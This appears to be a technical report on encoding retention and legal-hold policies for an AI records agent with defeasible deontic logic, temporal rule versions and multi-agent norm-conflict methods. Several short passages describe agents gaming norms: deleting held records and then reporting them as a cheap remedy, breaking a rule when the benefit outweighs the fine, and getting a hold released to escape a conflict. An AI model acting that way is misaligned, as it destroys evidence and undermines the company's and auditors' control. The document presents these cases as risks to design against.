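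An encoding that ignores priorities, as a plain SHACL check does, mistakes an exception for a violation and lists r1 as violated. Adding a condition such as "not yet deleted" to r2 makes the opposite mistake of treating a violation as an exception. The ban then disappears from the output as soon as someone breaks it, as in input/output logic.

### The reparation chain

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced the operator ⊗ to write a duty and its remedy as one norm. In the chain a ⊗ b, a is obligatory, and if someone violates that duty, b becomes obligatory and compensates for the violation. Together, r2 and r3 become:

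hold ⇒ O not-delete ⊗ report

The agent must keep the record and, if it is deleted, report the deletion to counsel within two working days. The encoding must preserve this order, because an ordinary "or" would let the agent fulfil the norm equally well by keeping the record or by reporting its deletion.

The duty to report comes into force when the engine has established all of the following:

1. The record is held, so the rule applies (+∂_C hold).
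2. The duty to keep the record is in force (+∂_O not-delete).
3. Someone has deleted the record (+∂_C delete).
4. No undefeated rule opposes the duty to report.

The second condition excludes lawful deletions. Suppose a court orders the company to delete a held record, and the company has ranked a rule about court orders above r2. The duty to keep the record no longer follows, so the deletion violates nothing and nobody has to report it. The plain rule "hold, delete ⇒ O report" would still require a report. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) gives a more harmful example, in which a plain rule about destroying illegally collected data would also require an organisation to destroy data it had collected lawfully.

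Some versions leave out the second condition. In the argumentation framework of Governatori and colleagues, an argument for a later duty in a chain requires arguments that the earlier steps did not happen, but does not require arguments that those steps were obligatory. If the company had set no priority between r1 and r2, this framework would derive a duty to report the deletion without establishing that the deletion was forbidden.

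### Three histories of one record

Suppose counsel places a record under hold, and the agent either keeps it or deletes it on a Monday.

| History | Duty to keep the record | Duty to report | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record kept | Fulfilled | Never arises | Compliant |
| Deleted Monday, reported Wednesday | Violated | Fulfilled | Compensated |
| Deleted Monday, no report by the end of Wednesday | Violated | Violated | In violation |

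Governatori and Rotolo call a situation ideal if the rule is followed, sub-ideal if it is broken but the resulting duty is performed, and non-ideal if neither happens. After a breach, the sub-ideal and non-ideal cases are identical until the resulting duty is performed or its deadline passes, so software also needs a label for pending duties.

Governatori defines "weakly compliant" in two ways in the same paper. The first definition applies to a history in which every violation has been compensated, as in the second row. The second applies to a process that has at least one compliant way of being carried out. A process in which most routes end in an unreported deletion could meet the second definition.

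### Merging chains from separate clauses

r2 and r3 come from separate clauses, so an encoder who follows the principle of isomorphism would write them separately and let software build the chain. Governatori and Rotolo give a rule for this. If one norm makes a obligatory under the conditions Γ, and another makes c obligatory under the conditions Δ when a does not hold, the two merge as follows:

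Γ ⇒ O a and Δ, ¬a ⇒ O c yield Γ, Δ ⇒ O a ⊗ c

In the second history, the agent is in violation before the merge even though it sent the report, because r2 has no remedy attached. After the merge, the history counts as compensated.

Further clauses can lengthen the chain or start a new one:

| New clause in the Legal Hold Policy | Merged result |
|---|---|
| If nobody reports the deletion in time, notify the board | hold ⇒ O not-delete ⊗ report ⊗ notify-board |
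| If anyone deletes a held record, restore it from backup | A second chain, hold ⇒ O not-delete ⊗ restore |

Under the second clause, the agent owes both remedies. Under the first, the company has to decide whether notifying the board makes up for the missing report. Governatori's main definition counts the original violation as compensated in that case, but the paper also offers a stricter one that does not.

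The merged chain makes the original rules redundant, so the program can drop them from its working copy once all merging is finished. Before then, a rule that looks redundant may still be needed to build another chain. The encoder should keep the original rules, with their clause labels, for auditors.

The merged norm also has the conditions of both clauses. If r3 covered only EU customers, the chain would apply only to their records, and the plain r2 would remain alongside it. Under Governatori and Rotolo's definitions, deleting an EU customer's record would then still count as an uncompensated violation of r2, even if the deletion was reported. The encoder could avoid this by writing separate versions of r2 for EU and other customers, but the encoding would then follow the text less closely.

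### Duties to achieve and duties to maintain

r2 and r3 relate to time differently. r2 imposes a maintenance obligation, which the agent must meet at every moment from the start of the hold until its release. r3 imposes an achievement obligation, which the agent meets by sending one report before the deadline. In Governatori's definitions, a duty o is in force from step n to step m of a history t, and State(t, k) contains what is true after step k:

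- A maintenance obligation is violated if o ∉ State(t, k) for at least one k from n to m.
- An achievement obligation is violated if o ∉ State(t, k) for every k from n to m.

An engine can therefore detect a broken maintenance obligation immediately, but it must wait until the deadline to detect a broken achievement obligation. Rule r1 requires deletion after 24 months but sets no deadline, so an agent could postpone the deletion forever without violating it. The encoder should ask the department for a deadline.

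Some achievement obligations are preemptive, meaning that an act done before the duty arises also fulfils it. r3 is non-preemptive, since nobody can report a deletion that has not happened. Some achievement obligations are perdurant, meaning that they remain in force after being violated. For example, under the Australian telecommunications code, a supplier must acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days, and must still acknowledge it after missing the deadline.

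r3 does not settle whether a late report is still due. Treating the duty as perdurant is safer, because counsel needs to know about the deletion anyway. In Governatori's notation, the chain becomes:

hold ⇒ [OM] not-delete ⊗ [OANPP] report

OM stands for a maintenance obligation, and OANPP for a non-preemptive, perdurant achievement obligation. If the agent reports Monday's deletion on Friday, it no longer owes the report, but missing the deadline is still a violation.

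### Checking business processes with Regorous

Regorous is a program that checks whether a company's procedures comply with encoded rules before anyone carries them out. It needs a diagram of the procedure in which someone has annotated each task with its effects. It then works through every possible order of tasks:

1. It adds the effects of the current task to what was already true, letting new effects replace contradictory old ones.
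2. It uses the SPINdle engine to derive the duties that now come into force, and carries over those still outstanding.
3. It marks each duty as fulfilled, violated or pending, and checks whether any violations have been compensated.

If Regorous finds a problem, it lists the tasks and rules involved. The result depends on the annotations, so Regorous would miss the violation of r2 if nobody had noted that an "archive" task also deletes the original record.

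Governatori reports a test from May and June 2012 on the complaints chapter of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. The chapter has about 100 paragraphs, and the code defines about 120 terms. Encoding the chapter by hand took 176 rules, 33 of them definitions, with 223 atoms and only 7 priorities. The rules contained 90 distinct achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and 5 that applied at a single moment, such as the duty to acknowledge a telephone complaint immediately.

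The company that took part had no written process models, so the researchers drew them with its experts. Regorous found several places where existing practice did not comply with the new code. The company already knew about some of these, but others were new to its analysts, who accepted them as real problems. The team then changed the existing processes and designed new ones, which gave six models in total.

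This is good evidence that the method can find real problems in a regulation of practical size. We can conclude little about its accuracy, because the paper covers only one company and does not count the problems or estimate how many Regorous missed.

Five of the six models took seconds to check. The largest, with 41 tasks, took about 40 seconds on a laptop. Its eleven two-way choices and one three-way choice allow up to 6,144 combinations even without loops, and each further two-way choice can double that number. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen prove in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard* that checking compliance is computationally hard even for well-structured processes and conditional duties with deadlines. This difficulty mainly affects checks of whole procedures in advance, because an auditor who checks what an agent did has only one history to examine.

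### The dispute over temporal logic

Other compliance checkers use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of states. G a means that a holds from now on, and F a means that a holds now or at some later point. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori argues that such checkers can approve illegal conduct when the history includes a compensated violation. The example is a fictional privacy act with three sections:

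- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it compensates for the collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

An organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information without accessing it. Destroying it compensates for collecting it illegally, but the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so it was also forbidden to collect medical information. About a dozen legal professionals whom Governatori consulted all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

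The LTL encoding in the paper translates "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "happens at some point". If A stands for collecting personal information and D for collecting medical information, part of the third section becomes G ¬A → G ¬D. The organisation did collect personal information, so G ¬A is false and the whole formula is true whether or not it also collected medical information. The other formulas are also true, so a checker would approve the entire history. Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, make a similar objection to business process checkers based on temporal logic.

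The company could run into the same problem if it banned agents from purging a held record's backups unless they had permission to delete the record. An agent might delete the record, purge its backups and report the deletion. The report would compensate for the deletion without making the purge permissible.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, since "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". With C for a court order and B for destroying the personal information, they describe the violating histories as:

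F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

This formula is true if, at some point without a court order, the organisation collects medical information, or collects personal information that it does not later destroy. Two more formulas describe the fully compliant and the compensated histories, and every history satisfies exactly one of the three.

The reply shows that LTL can express the example, and Governatori had already conceded that the paradox affects one encoding rather than LTL itself. The remaining objection is that people must work out which histories are legal before they can write such formulas. This objection has some force, because the act makes the collection of medical information depend on permission to collect personal information, but the formula replaces that permission with a court order. If the legislature later allowed the collection of personal information with the customer's consent,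 the encoder would have to remember to change the medical part too. In defeasible deontic logic, the permission itself can be a condition of the rule, so the medical part would not need to change.

### When an agent treats the remedy as a price

Suppose the company is running out of storage, and its agent can free some space by deleting held records. If the agent rejects only plans that end with an uncompensated violation, it can delete the records and compensate by reporting the deletions, which takes a few seconds. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes a planner with this kind of test, which allows plans that violate norms only if they also repair the violations. The test makes sense when a breach is unavoidable, but it does not prevent deliberate breaches.

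Governatori and Rotolo observe that a norm with a sanction can look, to the person subject to it, like a choice between complying and accepting the sanction. However, the permissions they propose to derive from a chain do not include permission to break the first duty. The chain for r2 and r3 gives the agent permission to keep the record and, once someone has deleted it, to report the deletion.

When choosing a plan, an agent should therefore treat the ban on deletion as binding and ignore the remedy. If every available plan violates some duty, it should ask a person. Once a violation has occurred, the chain determines what the agent must do in response.

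The company also has to decide whether the report compensates for the deletion at all. r3 requires a report, but nothing in the policy suggests that reporting makes up for lost evidence. Governatori acknowledges that some duties triggered by a violation do not legally compensate for it, yet the merging rule turns every such duty into a remedy. If the board does not regard a report as making amends, the encoder should exempt r3 from merging and write it separately:

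O not-delete, delete ⇒ O report

The agent still has to report the deletion, but this version labels the second history "in violation". That seems closer to the text of r3, and it gives the agent less reason to think that reporting a deletion makes it permissible.

With either encoding, the engine still proves O not-delete after the deletion, because a contrary fact does not defeat a duty. The log should give each violation its own entry, identifying the deleted record and the time, and store any compensation separately so that a later report does not overwrite the breach. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* describes an early approach that marked violations with a single atom and could not represent several violations of the same norm. An auditor reading a log built that way could not distinguish an agent that deleted one held record by mistake from one that deleted and reported a hundred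 every week.

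## Recording amendments and repeals

An auditor usually reads the log months after the events, and by then someone may have amended the rules. If the encoder overwrites r1 whenever the Retention Standard changes, the auditor can't rederive the agent's earlier verdicts. The rule base therefore has to keep old rules and record when each one applied.

### Derogation, abrogation and annulment

| Change | What it does | Company example |
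|---|---|---|
| Derogation | Makes a partial exception to a norm | The department sends business customers' records to an account manager for review instead of deleting them |
| Abrogation | Repeals a norm for the future | The department repeals r1 from 1 March 2026 |
| Annulment | Removes a norm with retroactive effect | The board finds that the department had no authority to issue r1 and annuls it from 2023 |

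Lawyers say that abrogation takes effect ex nunc ("from now") and annulment ex tunc ("from then"). But Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, point out that some abrogations are also retroactive, though they block only some of the norm's effects. In their example, a norm from 2006 classifies anyone with an income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature retroactively repeals the first norm, lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and grants needy people medical aid. If the repeal is an annulment, someone who earned 4,000 euros never had a right to the housing. If it is an abrogation, jurists may argue that this person keeps the housing but no longer counts as needy, and so gets no medical aid.

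Terminology varies here too. *Norm-system revision* (2010) uses "derogation" for removing a norm altogether.

### Contracting a set of norms

The older of two research traditions treats repeal as an operation on a set. It began with Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, and grew into a general theory of belief revision that the two published with Gärdenfors in 1985. The theory is called AGM after their initials. It represents beliefs as a set K that contains all its own logical consequences. Contraction, written K ÷ a, removes a and enough other statements that a no longer follows. Revision first removes whatever contradicts the new statement and then adds it:

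K * a = (K ÷ ¬a) + a

Governatori and Rotolo tried to apply this to defeasible logic and found several problems. Suppose the company also has a rule that if the agent must delete a record, it must purge the backups. Contracting by the duty to delete leaves the duty to purge in place, because it is a separate conclusion. Removing everything that follows from the duty to delete can remove too much, because another rule may require the purge anyway.

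Using contraction to withdraw a fact can even change the law. Suppose people with a high income pay the top tax rate, and Nino has a high income. One definition of contraction satisfies all the AGM postulates, yet using it to withdraw the fact about Nino's income leaves a rule that everyone pays the top rate.

Base revision changes the rules themselves instead of their conclusions. Deleting r1 works for an annulment, but it also removes the rule's earlier effects, which an abrogation should usually leave in place. Retroactive changes cause a further problem because they can create several versions of the rule base for the same month, and a simple sequence of rule sets can hold only one. This happens, for example, if the board adopts a rule in May with effect from January and then repeals it in June, also with effect from January.

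Later results are mixed. Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2009) replaced the statements in AGM theory with rules, written as pairs, as in input/output logic. They found that some AGM properties cannot be expressed for rules and that others are consistent only with some logics. Rotolo (2010) softened the earlier criticism in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, which shows that base revision can, under some restrictions, capture significant aspects of all three kinds of change. For an auditor, the main drawback is still the lack of dates.

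### Rules with dates

The other tradition writes each change as a rule. Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues (2005), in *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, use meta-rules that annul, substitute or derogate from other rules, and attach dates to facts, conclusions and rules. The result is a form of temporal defeasible logic. It keeps three times apart:

- **Time in force:** when the engine may use a rule.
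- **Time of effect:** when the rule's conclusion holds. Riveret (2008), in *Interactions between Normative Systems and Software Cognitive Agents*, gives the example of a rule that suspends a dangerous driver's licence for a year, starting from the offence.
- **Viewpoint:** the date of the version of the rule base that the engine consults.

A rule's label then stands for different contents on different dates. In the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo write +∂ t@v q when q is provable at time t from the version of the rule base at v. To answer such a query, the engine:

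1. collects the rules in version v, including those carried over from earlier versions;
2. keeps only the rules in force at time t;
3. applies the usual proof conditions to them.

In their example, a tax rule in force from 1 January sets the top rate on 28 February at 50%. On 15 February, the legislature changes the rate to 30%. Someone who files a return on 20 January faces a rate of 50%, while someone who files after 15 February faces 30%, although both rules concern the rate on 28 February.

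Priorities also need dates. In January 2007, South East Queensland banned watering gardens but let odd-numbered houses water on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. For those houses, the permission overrides the ban only on those three days. The company should therefore record when r2 > r1 took effect, and LegalRuleML has time elements that can store such dates.

### The February deletion

Suppose a customer closed an account on 10 January 2024. The record was not under hold and had no open complaint, and the agent deleted it on 10 February 2026, when the account had been closed for 25 months. On 1 March 2026, the department changed r1's period from 24 to 36 months. On 15 June, an auditor asks whether the deletion was right.

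Riveret notes that one can encode an amendment by repealing the old rule and introducing a new one. If the repeal is an abrogation, the 24-month version stays in force for dates before 1 March. If it is an annulment, we assume that the 36-month version replaces the 24-month one from 2023 onwards. The rule about purging backups is unchanged.

| Question | Query | Abrogation | Annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
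| Did the agent have to delete the record, under the rules as they stood that day? | 10 Feb@10 Feb | Yes | Yes |
| Did it have to delete the record, under the rules as they stand in June? | 10 Feb@15 June | Yes | No |
| Did it have to purge the backups, under the rules as they stand in June? | 10 Feb@15 June | Yes | No |
| Must it now delete a record whose account closed 25 months ago? | 15 June@15 June | No | No |

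The agent acted correctly under the rules it had, even if the department later annulled them, because a retroactive change does not alter the February version of the rule base. An auditor should therefore judge the agent by the answer in the first row. The answer in the second row affects what the company does next, such as restoring the record from a backup.

Even after an annulment, the deletion violates no rule, because r1 requires deletion after a certain period but doesn't forbid deleting a record sooner, and neither does any other rule. If the department meant 36 months as a minimum, the encoder has to add a rule such as "not-closed36 ⇒ O not-delete". Making that rule retroactive would turn the February deletion into a violation that the agent could not have avoided. Riveret notes that criminal law mostly rules out retroactive provisions, and the company would do well to follow the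 same principle when it assesses staff or agents.

#### Conclusions that carry over

Some variants of the logic carry conclusions over from one version of the rule base to the next. This is a problem for the third row because the duty to purge the backups came from a rule that nobody annulled, so removing r1 alone would let that duty continue into June. Governatori and Rotolo first find every conclusion that might depend on the annulled rule. They then add rules that mark these conclusions as annulled and defeaters that block them. If an independent rule also requires the purge, the duty survives. In their own four-rule example, an abrogation adds one rule and an annulment adds eight.

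An annulment can also take away something people relied on. In an example from Riveret, anyone who owes tax A is exempt from tax B. Once the legislature annuls tax A, the exemption from tax B no longer follows.

Abrogation leaves open whether duties that arose under the old rule persist. Suppose another record reached 24 months in February, but the agent had not deleted it by 1 March. If the duty persists, the agent must still delete the record in June. If it does not, the duty lapses until the account has been closed for 36 months. The logic allows both outcomes, so the amendment should specify which one applies.

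The 2005 paper uses ⊥ for an annulled rule, but the 2008 paper uses ⊥ for an abrogated rule and ∅ for an annulled one.

### When two amendments conflict

Governatori and colleagues list the combinations of changes that conflict. For example, annulling a rule conflicts with amending it or derogating from it. The changes conflict only if they take effect at the same instant, so the department can amend r1 from 1 March and annul it from 1 April.

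Suppose the department changes r1's period to 36 months from 1 March, and a new board policy changes it to 12 months from the same day. A priority between the two amendments would settle the matter. If the company has not entered one, Riveret describes three possible results:

- With ambiguity propagation, the engine keeps both amended versions as alternatives.
- With strong ambiguity blocking, it applies neither amendment and does not derive the original rule either.
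- With weak ambiguity blocking, it applies neither amendment and keeps the original 24-month rule.

Riveret prefers strong blocking because it is more cautious and because a rule should not have two contents at once. For the company, strong blocking would suspend routine deletion, which prevents irreversible mistakes but could leave the company holding personal data for too long. Weak blocking would keep the agent deleting records under a retention period that both the department and the board wanted to replace. It seems better for the software to reject the second amendment until someone decides which one prevails.

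Two amendments to different parts of a rule need not conflict. If one changes r1's period and another changes "delete" to "anonymise", the engine can apply both. Riveret also describes pairs of amendments that keep reversing each other, and rules that trigger their own amendment. The company should test for such loops before it publishes a new version.

### How a derogation differs from a higher-priority exception

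r2 is an exception to r1 only because its conclusion is incompatible and the company has entered r2 > r1. The Legal Hold Policy need not mention r1, and r2 stays in force if the department repeals r1. A derogation, by contrast, is a change to a particular rule, with its own dates.

The 2005 paper exists in two versions, which encode derogation differently. Both add a narrower rule with the new conclusion, here "closed24, business ⇒ O review". They differ in how they stop r1:

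| Method | Second rule added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Block the conclusion | closed24, business ⇝ not-delete | Opposes every rule that requires deletion |
| Switch off the rule | closed24, business ⇒ not-r1 | Stops r1 only |

Suppose the company also has a rule that it must delete a record when the customer asks for erasure, and a business customer whose account closed 30 months ago asks for this. The defeater blocks the duty to delete unless the erasure rule has priority over it. Switching off r1 does not affect the erasure rule, which is presumably what the department intended.

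Both methods copy r1's condition into the added rules. When the department changes r1 to 36 months, business records will still go to review after 24 months unless someone amends the copies too. The encoder should therefore link each derogation to the rule it modifies, so that software can list the derogations whenever that rule changes.

### Agents that plan while norms change

Some agents receive new norms during ordinary conversation. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built SocialBot, an agent in Microsoft Teams that answers questions about users' preferences. Users can tell it what they like and who it may share this with. SocialBot stores each instruction with its context, the behaviour it concerns, a verdict (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and a timestamp, and it never edits or deletes old instructions.

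Before sharing a preference, SocialBot checks whether its owner currently permits this. Sharing is forbidden by default, and three principles settle conflicts between instructions:

- A later prohibition cancels a permission if it covers everything that the permission allows.
- A later permission creates an exception to a prohibition that covers it.
- If a prohibition covers only part of what a permission allows, the prohibition prevails wherever both apply, regardless of which came first.

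In one test dialogue, Plato tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. Socrates asks what Plato likes, and SocialBot correctly refuses to answer. The prohibition covers all drinks but applies only to Socrates, while the permission covers only juice and does not mention Socrates, so neither rule falls entirely within the other.

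The researchers proved that their rules never make an act both permissible and impermissible. They also tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering every combination of conflicts, preferences and questions in their design, and it gave the expected answer in all of them. This is good evidence that the program applies its rules correctly, but the test covered only one action, and the researchers wrote the expected answers themselves.

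The method would need changes before the company could use it. It handles one person's norms at a time, so it cannot resolve a conflict between the department and the board. It also treats obligations as permissions, so r1 would allow the agent to delete old records without requiring it to.

Because SocialBot keeps every instruction, a developer could reconstruct its verdict on an earlier date by ignoring later instructions. But the single timestamp records only when SocialBot received an instruction, so it cannot represent an annulment, or an amendment announced in February that takes effect in March.

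### The cost of adding time

Adding dates to defeasible logic need not make reasoning much slower. In *Temporal Extensions to Defeasible Logic*, Governatori and Terenziani (2007) add durations to facts and delays between a rule's condition and its conclusion. They prove that the extended logic keeps the computational properties of the original, whose conclusions Maher had shown can be computed in linear time. *Computing Temporal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2013) gives an efficient algorithm for finding all the conclusions of a theory with dates. In *Implementing Temporal Defeasible Logic for Modeling Legal Reasoning*, Rubino, Governatori and Rotolo (2010) present a working implementation and apply it to a real regulation.

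However, the theory grows with every change. In Governatori and Rotolo's construction, an annulment adds three rules, plus up to two for each other rule in the rule base. Annulling one of a thousand rules could add about 2,000 rules, although the number will be much smaller if few conclusions depend on the annulled rule.

Most of this need not slow the agent down. Whenever an amendment takes effect, the company can extract the rules in force and give the agent only those. The engine then needs the full history only to answer an auditor's queries. Those can take longer, especially if conclusions persist and the engine also has to work through earlier versions.

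## Assigning rules to roles in multi-agent systems

The company's rules do not always identify who has to carry them out. r4 mentions "staff and the agent", but r3 requires a report to counsel without naming a sender. This does little harm while the company has one agent. Suppose it now uses three, for support, billing and records, and the billing agent deletes a held record. The engine derives O report, but each agent can leave the report to the others, and an auditor cannot tell which of them violated r3.

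Researchers on normative multi-agent systems have worked on this problem since the 1990s. A multi-agent system is a group of software agents acting in a shared environment, often with different designers and aims. It is normative if it represents its norms explicitly. *Fencing the Open Fields* (2006) argues that such systems may need the kinds of regulation that work in human affairs.

Multi-agent systems usually attach each norm to a role. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, write O_{agent:role} in front of an act to show who must do it and in what role. They also record each action with the agent, its role and the time. If r3 names the records role, the company can replace the agent in that role without rewriting the rule, and the log still shows which agent held the role on a given day.

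### Three models of closing an account

To close a customer account, someone has to confirm the request, settle the last invoice and set a date for deleting the records. Three well-known models divide this work differently.

Hübner, Sichman and colleagues (2002), in *MOISE+*, extend an earlier model called MOISE. They describe an organization's structure, its functioning and the norms that join the two, because most earlier models covered only structure or only functioning. The structural part lists roles and groups, and how many agents may hold each role. The functional part divides a goal into smaller goals and bundles these into missions. The norms then assign missions to roles:

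| Role | Norm | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Obligation | Confirm the request |
| Billing | Obligation | Settle the invoice |
| Records | Obligation | Check for a hold and set the deletion date |
| Records supervisor | Permission | Check for a hold and set the deletion date |

If the group must have exactly one records agent, an auditor who finds that nobody checked for a hold knows whose duty it was.

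OperA, which Virginia Dignum developed in the early 2000s, separates what the organization wants from what each agent has agreed to do. The organizational model defines roles, objectives and norms, such as closing every account within five days of a request. An agent that takes on a role accepts a contract, which may add its own terms, such as limiting one billing agent to refunds below €100. Agents make further contracts for particular interactions. This suits a company that buys agents from several suppliers, but an auditor has to read the contracts as well as the policies.

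Electronic institutions regulate what agents communicate. A designer divides the task into scenes, each with its own roles and a protocol that fixes which messages an agent may send at each point. Here, there could be separate scenes for the request, payment and records. The records agent cannot enter the records scene until the billing agent has sent "invoice settled" in the payment scene. Designers define these rules in a graphical tool called ISLANDER, and a program called AMELI runs the institution and checks messages against them. AMELI checks only messages sent through the institution, so an agent with direct access to the database could still delete a record.

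### Preventing violations or punishing them

Hübner (2009), in *Organisational Programming*, lists regimentation and enforcement among the ways to apply an organization's rules. Regimentation makes violations impossible, whereas enforcement detects them and responds. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier prevent violations with S-MOISE+, a framework that ensures the agents running on it follow the constraints in a MOISE+ model. *Multi-Agent Organizational Model for eContracting* adds sanctions to MOISE+. Vasconcelos and colleagues also let the authority that forbids an action fine an agent for doing it.

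Prevention (regimentation) is the better choice for r2, because a fine cannot restore a deleted record. It requires software that can detect the act beforehand and stop it, for instance by blocking a tool call. Prevention works less well for duties to act. Blocking cannot make an agent send the report that r3 requires, so the company has to monitor the deadline and have someone else send the report if the agent doesn't. Prevention also makes encoding errors harder to work around, since an agent or employee who notices that a rule is wrong cannot break it.

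Sanctions work only if the agent gives them weight. *Detection and resolution of normative conflicts in multi-agent systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2017) describes an architecture in which agents choose between two conflicting norms by adding up their motivations, including rewards and punishments. Such an agent would delete a held record whenever the benefit outweighed the fine, just as an agent might break a rule because it was willing to carry out the remedy. A fine means little to an AI agent with no money of its own. The company could withdraw the agent's access to the database, but this would mainly prevent the next violation.

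### Conflicts that come from roles

An agent with two roles can inherit duties that nobody has checked against each other. In an example by Cholvy and Cuppens, a Christian ought not to kill a neighbour, and a soldier ought to kill an enemy when ordered to. Each role's norms are consistent on their own, but a Christian soldier who receives the order faces a conflict. Cholvy and Cuppens resolve it by ranking the roles, so that every norm of the higher role overrides any conflicting norm of the lower one.

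Ranking whole roles would be too crude for the company. Suppose one agent is both records clerk, with the duty in r1, and assistant to counsel, with the ban in r2. Ranking the assistant's role higher protects held records, but it also lets a minor guideline for assistants, such as keeping copies of routine letters, override the clerk's duty to delete them. The superiority relation avoids this problem because it ranks individual rules. The company could instead prohibit anyone from holding both roles, but then one agent would have a duty to delete the record and another would have a duty to preserve it.

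The rules for a single role can also conflict. Günay and Yolum give the example of a conference reviewer who must review every assigned paper but must not review a colleague's. The organizers can override one duty, narrow its condition, or let the reviewer delegate the paper to another reviewer who has time for it.

Role hierarchies spread norms further. In MOISE+, obl(ρ, m, tc) means that an agent in role ρ ought to commit to mission m during the periods tc, and per(ρ, m, tc) means that it may. If ρ ⊏ ρ′ means that ρ′ is a more specialised version of ρ, the rules for obligations, which the blogger 6DAN_HUST (2010) reproduces with credit to Hübner and colleagues, are:

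- obl(ρ, m, tc) ⇒ per(ρ, m, tc)
- obl(ρ, m, tc) ∧ ρ ⊏ ρ′ ⇒ obl(ρ′, m, tc)

A company-wide duty for all staff roles to keep correspondence for five years would therefore apply to the records clerk, whom r1 requires to delete some of the same letters earlier. A search that compares only norms written for the same role misses this conflict. Santos and colleagues describe a program that first passes each norm down the hierarchy. In their example, a permission given to a university passes to an institute, then to the role of professor there, and finally to a professor called John.

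Delegation also raises the question of whom the new bearer answers to. Suppose the head of the department orders a lead agent to close an account, and the lead agent delegates the hold check to a helper. Vasconcelos and colleagues distinguish delegation that preserves authority, where the helper answers to the department head, from delegation of authority, where the helper answers to the lead agent. The choice affects later conflicts if the company applies lex superior. Under delegation of authority, the duty to check for a hold carries only the lead agent's rank, so a team manager's instruction could override it.

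### Norms that overlap only for some values

Two norms may conflict for only a few records. Vasconcelos and colleagues find the exact overlap and remove it from one norm. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same techniques in *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*.

Take a duty to delete all records older than 24 months and a ban on deleting any record in case 17. Let delete(X, M, K) mean deleting record X, which is M months old and belongs to case K. A and R stand for any agent and any role, and the constraints on a norm follow the symbol ∘:

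- O_{A:R} delete(X, M, K) ∘ {M > 24}
- F_{A′:R′} delete(X′, M′, K′) ∘ {K′ = 17}

The program makes three checks:

1. It looks for a substitution that makes the agents, roles and acts identical, a step called unification. Replacing each variable in the ban with its counterpart in the duty does this.
2. It merges the constraints into {M > 24, K = 17} and checks whether they have a solution. They do, for example with M = 30 and K = 17.
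3. It checks that the periods in which the norms are active overlap.

If all three succeed, the norms conflict. The program resolves the conflict by curtailment, which means adding the negation of one norm's constraints to the other:

| Norm curtailed | New constraints | Effect on a 30-month-old record in case 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to delete | M > 24, K ≠ 17 | The agent must keep it |
| Ban on deleting | K = 17, M ≤ 24 | The agent must delete it |

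The company therefore needs a policy for which norm to curtail. Vasconcelos and colleagues can express lex posterior and lex superior as such policies. If no policy applies, their algorithm curtails the new norm. This default is dangerous here because the company would normally adopt the ban when the lawsuit begins, after the duty is already in place. Unless someone had already entered a policy, the algorithm would curtail the ban and the agent would go on deleting the older evidence.

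A norm with several constraints splits when it is cut out of another. Suppose the ban covers only records in case 17 that belong to EU customers. Negating "case 17 and EU" gives "not case 17 or not EU", so the program replaces the duty with two:

- Delete records older than 24 months that are not in case 17.
- Delete records older than 24 months that do not belong to EU customers.

Together these versions cover every old record except those under the ban. But if a new norm conflicts with n existing norms that have c constraints each, curtailing the new norm can produce cⁿ versions, or 59,049 for ten norms with three constraints each. If the policies instead preserve a new norm with three constraints and curtail the ten old ones, the result is only 30 versions. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the worst case is unlikely in practice.

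Curtailment is also awkward to undo. When case 17 ends, the program has to return to the norms it had before the ban and adopt every later norm again. If it uses r2 > r1 instead, both rules keep their original wording, and r1 applies again as soon as the hold ends. The curtailed duty also mixes content from two documents, so it is as hard to trace as the version of r1 with the hold exception written into it.

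When checking compliance, Vasconcelos and colleagues count an expired obligation as fulfilled if at least one action falls within its scope. An agent could then satisfy a duty to delete all old records by deleting one of them, so whoever encodes the norms should create a separate duty for each record.

Some overlaps appear only after the program breaks an act into parts. In the paper's rescue scenario, a commander must evacuate stranded workers, and nobody may fly a helicopter in bad weather. The words "evacuate" and "fly" do not match, but an added axiom states that evacuating includes gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter and lifting people out. The program applies the duty to each part and finds that the duty to fly conflicts with the ban on flying in bad weather. Someone has to write these axioms, which the paper acknowledges is not trivial.

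### What the 2017 survey found

Santos and colleagues classify methods by whether they detect conflicts before or while the system runs, and by whether they find only direct conflicts or also indirect ones. A direct conflict is visible in the norms themselves, as when one norm requires an act and another bans it. Recognizing an indirect conflict, such as the one between evacuating and flying, requires knowledge about the domain. Of the 28 detection papers they classify, 18 deal with indirect conflicts.

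Methods for resolving conflicts between norms can be divided into those that give one norm priority and those that change a norm, as curtailment does. Most use priorities. One of these methods applies lex posterior, the rule that the later norm prevails, only to norms from the same authority, because comparing dates across authorities can be misleading. The same method can have an agent plan a way to make one of the norms expire. The company should be careful with this, since an agent that must delete a record that is under a hold could resolve the conflict by getting the hold released.

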